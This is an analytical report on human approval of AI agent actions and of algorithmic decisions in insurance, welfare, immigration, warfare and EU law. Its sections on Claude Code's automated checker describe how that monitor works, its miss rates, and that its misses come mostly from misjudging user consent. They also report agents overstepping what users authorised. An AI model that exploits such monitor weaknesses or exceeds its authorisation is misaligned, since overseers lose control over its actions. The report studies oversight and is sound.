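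Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode, its automated checker, which uses an AI model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

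| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the checker would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the checker's. As with the Serengeti pictures, people and the machine tended to fail on the same cases.

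This calculation assumes that each tester would have answered the same way with a checker. A real reviewer might read less closely because the checker was there, or more closely if it left them far fewer prompts.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The fall is consistent with habituation and alert fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

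Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures, and shorter sessions would not have prevented them, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. The students in the app-store experiment described earlier did far better at the start, but they had learned in advance exactly which permissions to reject.

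Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so it is hard to say how well they could tell safe commands from dangerous ones. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands suggests a limited ability to recognise danger, and the 5% rate after a long run of prompts suggests almost none.

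There are other reasons for caution. The testers were working outside their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic has commercial as well as safety reasons to favour fewer prompts, because it sells the product and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resembled the ones it had designed the checker to block.

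### When people catch more

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

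Participants in one group approved or refused every action. They stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task but refused only about 6% of those the task required. Each decision took them about eight seconds. At that pace, the 154 prompts in an average session from the *Aegis OS* logs would take about 20 minutes, though they could take longer because shell commands are harder to understand than Yan's plain descriptions.

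Conditions were also easier because participants had only 18 requests to answer, and more than a third deserved scrutiny, so they did not face a long run of harmless prompts or have to spot a rare problem. Some requests were matters of taste. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The 59.6% is therefore not a detection rate for dangerous actions, but it suggests that the testers' 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

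A second group had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The referred actions included all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

The third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could have banned actions permanently, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved about two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of such actions. Some of its members joined later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups.

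### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate proves little on its own, as with the two reviewers compared earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

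Its comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can outline what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. They may want a different design, which has little to do with spotting danger, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command. The contrast is still evidence against the idea that people will approve whatever an agent proposes. They seem more willing to reject something they can understand and have an opinion about.

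The 97% also excludes actions that run without a prompt, and so without that safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the test results suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

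Many of them check some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to handle 150 prompts if dangerous requests look different from safe ones, but it fails when a familiar command such as "python3 setup.py" carries out a harmful action.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review and how carefully they reviewed the code that agents wrote. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference could be due to chance.

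One explanation is that reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. Developers can return to code on the screen, while a prompt interrupts their work and requires them to predict an action's effects. Some of those effects, such as an agent reading a password, never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

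Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. Something else about these developers' work may explain both their awareness and their lack of review, so awareness probably isn't the cause. But the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about agents will make them read the prompts.

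These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and they include people who approve only one type of action without close review. Doing so can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. It is harder to defend when the action is reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% said they often approve this way.

### Whether experienced users watch instead

People who stop reading prompts may still monitor the agent in other ways, as usage data published by Anthropic in February 2026 suggest. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the share of turns interrupted rising from about 5% to 9%.

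This could be a shift from approving actions (a human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (a human on the loop). The rise in interruptions is small, however, and part of it may occur simply because people who see no prompts cannot refuse an action and have to interrupt the agent to correct it.

Developers also seem to interrupt agents mainly over the quality of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting can rescue a task that has gone off course over several minutes, but it is much less useful against a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

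### Replacing the click with an automated checker

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions such as a configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

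Claude Code's auto mode allows actions such as reading files and editing the project without a check. Most other actions go to an AI model, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If the model flags an action, it then reasons through the case in a second check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

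The second look makes the checker less disruptive but also less sensitive. Anthropic tested it in March 2026 on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user authorised:

| | Safe actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The checker missed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so the test partly measures whether the checker can match an attentive person.

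In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The request sounds like permission, but it does not mention anything so drastic. In other cases, the checker gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action, so an approval given without thought can mislead an automated checker too.

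A person should have an advantage in catching this kind of error, because they know what they meant. The 1,053-tester study was a weak test of that advantage, because its commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were not working towards goals of their own. It shows that the checker is far better than a distracted person at recognising a flagrantly dangerous command. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous cases, where the checker performs worse and the user has information the checker lacks.

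The case for the checker is strongest where there would otherwise be no check. A quarter of sessions used to start with prompts off, and for those, stopping even 83% of overstepping actions is a large improvement. The checker also does not tire, and it spares people the interruptions that lead them to switch prompts off. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted it for this reason.

Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage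 would be lower even if it were no safer.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped improve the checker by testing it on synthetic attacks, and found that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. Willison nevertheless points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the checker let through, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, and would prefer to run agents where they cannot reach anything they could badly damage.

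The checker also makes users more dependent on the company that sells the agent. Users can add their own rules, but Anthropic decides how the checker weighs evidence of consent and how many misses to accept in order to interrupt users less often. The table above reflects one such choice. With the quick decision alone, the checker would have missed fewer overstepping actions but blocked about 850 of every 10,000 safe ones instead of 40. Users who would prefer that have no obvious way to choose it.

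Users also cannot always tell when approval decisions are automated. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking them. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. Codex, by contrast, has an explicit setting for automated review, but it applies to every tool in a session.

A person no longer decides on each action. How much protection this removes depends on how the person reviewed actions before. A developer who read each command and knew the project lost a real safeguard, and Anthropic concedes that for such people the change is "arguably a regression". A developer who approved everything lost very little protection, and no longer builds up a record of approvals that could make them look responsible for harm they had no real chance of noticing.

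Automated checking also means that Claude Code now prompts users mainly after the checker has blocked the agent several times. This is a form of exception-only oversight and has the weaknesses described earlier.

Users can keep some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that tell Claude Code to block an action or ask about it take effect before the checker. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that blocking rules apply even when prompts are off. A team could let the checker handle routine commands but require a person's approval for any change to its live systems.

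Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Reading a few important requests closely is more realistic than reading 154 closely. But the advice works only if someone has identified those changes in advance, because an agent that reaches a live database through an ordinary-looking command may not trigger a review.

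## Officials, doctors and soldiers who sign off machine decisions

Institutional rubber-stamping is approval without examination that an organisation's own arrangements make normal. It differs from fatigue in that a rested colleague would approve the same cases just as quickly. A developer who clicks through permission prompts can usually slow down, open the file or change the settings, but an insurance doctor or job-centre clerk often can't slow down or look further, because their employer decides how many cases they must clear and what they see of each one.

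Human review can turn into routine approval for several reasons. A quota or time limit may leave too little time to read a case, and a reviewer who cannot open the underlying file would gain little from extra time. Disagreeing may also take more work than agreeing. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions that the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This adds work only when staff disagree with the algorithm. Green lists the requirement among the safeguards that researchers should evaluate, since having to give reasons may prevent careless overrides.

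Fear of blame also encourages approval. An official who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision alone, while one who followed it can point to the recommendation.

### Insurance claims refused in batches

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for certain illnesses, and software flags claims that do not match the list. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors, who sign the refusals in batches.

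Former employees said that Cigna's doctors refused claims without seeing patient records. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

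The savings seem to have depended on the lack of review. Former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is probably less than an ordinary review would have cost.

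Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these decisions come after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether a patient receives care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

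The pace is good evidence that nobody examined the claims individually, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong. The scorecards counted refusals, so they do not provide an override rate either. Appeals are a poor measure of wrong refusals because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Even if every refusal had been wrong, an error rate based on successful appeals could not have exceeded about 5%.

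According to a later ProPublica article, a member of Congress wrote to Cigna about another group of refusals, about 80% of which were overturned. Those were refusals to approve treatment in advance, so they are weak evidence about PXDX. Two Cigna members have sued the company in California over the system, according to The Hospitalist, alleging that Cigna failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

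### Sorting the unemployed and prioritising migrants

In Poland, the reason for using an algorithm was also a reason for staff not to override it. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used one to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, frontline staff interviewed each person using a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. It then used the total to choose a profile.

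| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Mainly job placement, with other services if justified |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| III | 33% | Restricted |

The shares come from HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society. It adds that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, a clerk who asked about the main obstacle to finding work had to choose from 22 options. Clerks therefore used much of their judgement to match what the person said to one of those answers. A clerk could change the result by choosing a different answer without overruling the algorithm, and an override rate would not include this.

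Clerks had met the person and heard their story, so they had information that Cigna's doctors lacked. But *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how supporters presented the system as a way to correct clerks' uneven discretion and standardise assessments across the country. Every override would have brought back some of the variation the system was meant to remove. The government withdrew profiling after a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018).

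There is much less evidence about the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. It suggests actions to caseworkers, including enforcement against adults and children. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that critics feared caseworkers would "rubberstamp" its suggestions, while the government said the tool made work more efficient by guiding what caseworkers prioritise.

This is a plausible worry, but it is not a measurement of what caseworkers do. Prioritising cases can be less serious than deciding them if a caseworker then examines each one properly. But a wrong priority may still matter to someone whose case moves to the front of the queue for removal or whose application waits longer.

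Outsiders have had trouble finding out more about IPIC. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, decided in a freedom of information case that the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents about the tool to protect immigration controls. In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about the personal data that IPIC and a second tool process (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a campaign report, still lists IPIC among current deployments and calls it opaque.

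### Approving targets in Gaza

The most serious allegations concern the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender early in the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine (2024) based its investigation on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), the officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and that people with high scores became potential targets. The list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

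One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. That figure is one officer's account of their own practice, but other officers also described checks that lasted seconds. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Longreads (2024), which published an extract, also summarises the claim that the army did not require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

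Confirming only that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man, however long the check took. The officers said that intelligence staff knew the system was only about 90% accurate. If that means one in ten people on the list did not belong there, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 such people. The dataset behind Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers, and the check would not catch the mistake if the system marked a man because he resembled them.

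The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because gathering data about a person differs from analysing it. The important question is whether a proper analysis follows. Officers under pressure can skip an analysis that a directive requires, so the directive does not prove that they did one.

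*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to the military using AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them could lead to violations of the laws of war. If the data are faulty, even a patient analyst would need other evidence to check the tools' output.

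### Whether overseers correct errors and bias

The people in these cases may have agreed with a machine too readily. Giving them more time and authority would help only if they then disagreed with it in the right cases, and much of the research Green reviews suggests that people often don't.

Police have accepted wrong facial recognition matches without being ordered to follow the system. In London, officers overseeing a live system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

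American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but often in ways that make outcomes worse. Many courts use risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Green cites evidence from several places that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and so detain more people. Judges also often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

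Fear of blame may explain some of the extra detention. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody can know whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 people from each of two groups, and judges detain 100 people from one group and 200 from the other. The judges have overridden 15% of the recommendations, which looks like active oversight, but they have also created a gap between the groups that was not in the recommendations. The gap might be justified if the judges had relevant information that the tool lacked, but the override rate cannot show whether they did.

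Telling people more about an algorithm has not reliably helped them oversee it. Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to help people use predictions well, and in some cases made them trust wrong recommendations more. In another study, people were worse at detecting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. In simulated court decisions, risk scores also led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

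A study in Allegheny County found that child welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This is an important exception to the negative evidence because it concerns public officials making real decisions, though Green mentions it only briefly before turning to evidence that algorithmic errors can make experts' judgements worse. The result also suggests that the written justification the county requires did not stop staff from disagreeing with the algorithm.

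### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green's argument about government algorithms goes further than the claim that people are poor reviewers. It runs as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms to influence high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if overseers can find and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. In most of the available research, people cannot do this reliably.
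4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe, so agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.
5. It also shifts responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose and designed the system to the staff who operate it.

To support the first two steps, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of people.

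| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human step is enough to comply |
| Human discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and the usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Human input usually counts as meaningful if the person has the power to disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and considers all the relevant information. Some official guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that more overrides will not help if people override the wrong cases. A target for overrides could also lead officials to reject sound recommendations to improve their figures.

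The third step is the most open to challenge. Green calls the possible benefit of better-designed oversight "an open empirical question" and cites some evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. So the failure of most current arrangements does not show that all arrangements must fail. Green is still sceptical, partly because overseers have to check a system that is supposed to outperform them, a problem Crootof and colleagues also note.

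That last argument is weaker when the person has information that the machine lacks. A job-centre clerk who has spoken to the applicant may have such information, but Cigna's doctors did not, because they had neither met the patient nor opened the file.

The fourth step is about how institutions behave, and Green supports it with examples instead of a measured effect. A Wisconsin ruling allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when criticised, described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review. These examples show officials using human review to defend a system, but not that they would have given the system up without that defence, since they might have used it with no review at all.

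The fifth step does not depend on the third. Green argues that even if oversight worked well, focusing on the operator would reduce the pressure on the people who decided to use the algorithm.

Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would test the oversight before anyone depends on it, but it relies on the reviewers being more critical than the officials who wanted the system.

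### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about shifting responsibility to the operator. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a filter that kept clogging. Early news coverage nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the managers or the control room's designers.

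In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They responded wrongly, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilots then fail, the accident counts as their failure, even when years of automated flying have left them with little practice. The same reasoning can clear any system of blame if it passes its hardest cases to a person.

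Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that they always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and press reports blamed the computer.

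Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when people look for a culprit before investigators have finished. The operator's position also matters, and those at Three Mile Island were easier to blame because they knew that something was wrong. An approval button may also make a person easier to blame, because it creates a record that they could have said no, regardless of what they could see at the time.

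The wrongful arrest in Detroit fits this pattern closely. Green reports that all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the investigators, and so did the city's police chief, who said the technology had not failed despite having acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen to give the police such an error-prone tool.

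The idea fits Cigna's doctors less well. Nick van Terheyden, the patient in ProPublica's main example, suspected that the doctor who signed his refusal had not taken much care. Cigna had designed the process and set the pace, so that doctor should not take all the blame. But while the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to control the plant with misleading information, a doctor who signs 121,000 refusals in two months knows they have not examined the claims, and bears some responsibility for signing as though they had.

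### The case for keeping a person

One reply to these criticisms is that a named decision-maker is useful even if they catch few errors. People who lose a benefit or have a claim refused need someone to answer for the decision and a way to challenge it. A signature can also make it harder for an organisation to blame the outcome on the computer alone.

Van Terheyden's case gives this reply only limited support. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that showed van Terheyden had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found that the test was necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Correcting the refusal took an independent doctor with access to the record, and the name on the original letter did little by itself.

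Appeals also come after the harm, and the injured person has to start them. Van Terheyden, a doctor, continued after losing the first appeal, but many people would have given up. Appeals can do even less in a military setting, where the person affected by a mistake may be dead.

A second reply is that officials may rarely override a system because its recommendations are good. The recommendations can be good even when officials review nothing. If Cigna's list had identified only claims that its policies did not cover, the refusals would have been correct, and more careful doctors would have reached the same decisions more slowly. An organisation could test this by giving a random sample of approved decisions to independent reviewers who have the full file and enough time. If the reviewers agreed with nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that the system's recommendations are sound,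 but not that the officials' sign-off adds anything.

Removing the person altogether may be worse. Green rejects letting governments rely on algorithms alone, and Allegheny would be worse off without the staff who caught errors. Even a 20-second look at a target might stop an obvious mistake.

An organisation that cannot afford a proper review can still choose what happens to the cases nobody examines. Before Cigna put the nerve test on its list, it paid every claim for the test without opening the file, so the company bore the cost of any mistake instead of the patient.

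## What the law counts as human oversight

A rule on human oversight can require that a person be present, that they be able to find and correct errors, or that they measurably reduce the number of harmful errors that get through. Only the third requirement guarantees effective oversight. Someone who must sign every decision meets the first, and someone with training, information and authority meets the second even if they never use any of it. The main rules in the EU, the UK and California mostly require the ability to find and correct errors. Some also expect the person to examine each case, but none requires them to catch a given share of errors.

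### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help officials examine asylum claims. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because this requirement applies to the product, a provider can meet it even if the buyer's staff approve everything.

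The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A sixth requirement applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

| Subject | What reviewers must be able to do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Whether they notice any |
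| Automation bias | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on the output | Whether they rely on it less |
| Interpretation | Interpret the output correctly | How long they have for each case |
| Override | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether they do so in the right cases |
| Stopping | Bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Whether they know when to |
| Two-person check | Two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | How closely each of them looks |

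Of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues described earlier, Article 14 covers causal power (being able to override and stop the system) and epistemic access (understanding its limits and interpreting its output) fairly well. It addresses self-control only by mentioning automation bias, and it does not mention the reviewer's incentives.

The automation bias requirement is especially weak because awareness does not reliably make people more careful, as the survey by Wu and colleagues suggested. It is also hard to enforce, because to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake, an authority would need to know the right answer and what the reviewer would have decided without the AI.

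The two-person check is the strictest part of Article 14 because it forbids any action until both people have confirmed the match. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches will get past both. If they tend to make mistakes on the same faces, as many as 20% could. But national or EU law can waive the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers requiring two reviewers disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

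Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This rule concerns the actual reviewers, but it still requires capability, not results. Deployers can also organise their own staff and resources as they choose, and neither article limits how many cases a reviewer can be given. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but courts have not ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

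Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but nobody has to declare how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch.

### When the duties will apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

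If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with either article. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The same law weakened a related duty. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The separate duty to assign competent reviewers to high-risk systems remains.

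Official guidance on what Article 14 requires is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The July law requires the Commission to produce guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own recommendations, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), for use until the European standards are ready.

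Those standards may matter more than the guidelines. The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains that once the EU publishes an AI Act standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity. Authorities will then assume that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on overloaded reviewers, the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and keeping the two biometric reviewers independent. These clauses address the causes of nominal oversight much more directly than Article 14 does, although their headings do not show how strict they are.

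The draft also recognises "alert-triggered intervention" as one type of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and later review. Exception-only oversight could therefore be an accepted way to comply. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, but a different organisation often sets the reviewer's daily quota.

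### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions if a contract requires them, another law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

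Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Under the AI Act, however, adding a reviewer makes no difference to whether a system is covered. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification.

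Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a dispute over drivers' accounts that Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be more than symbolic.

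The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but would not reveal the weight it gave to each factor. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no useful protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

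The SCHUFA test comes closer than most to assessing what difference the person makes. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, a loan officer's signature on the letter isn't enough to show that a person made the decision. But the test only measures how much influence the machine has, so it doesn't show whether loan officers are right when they depart from the score.

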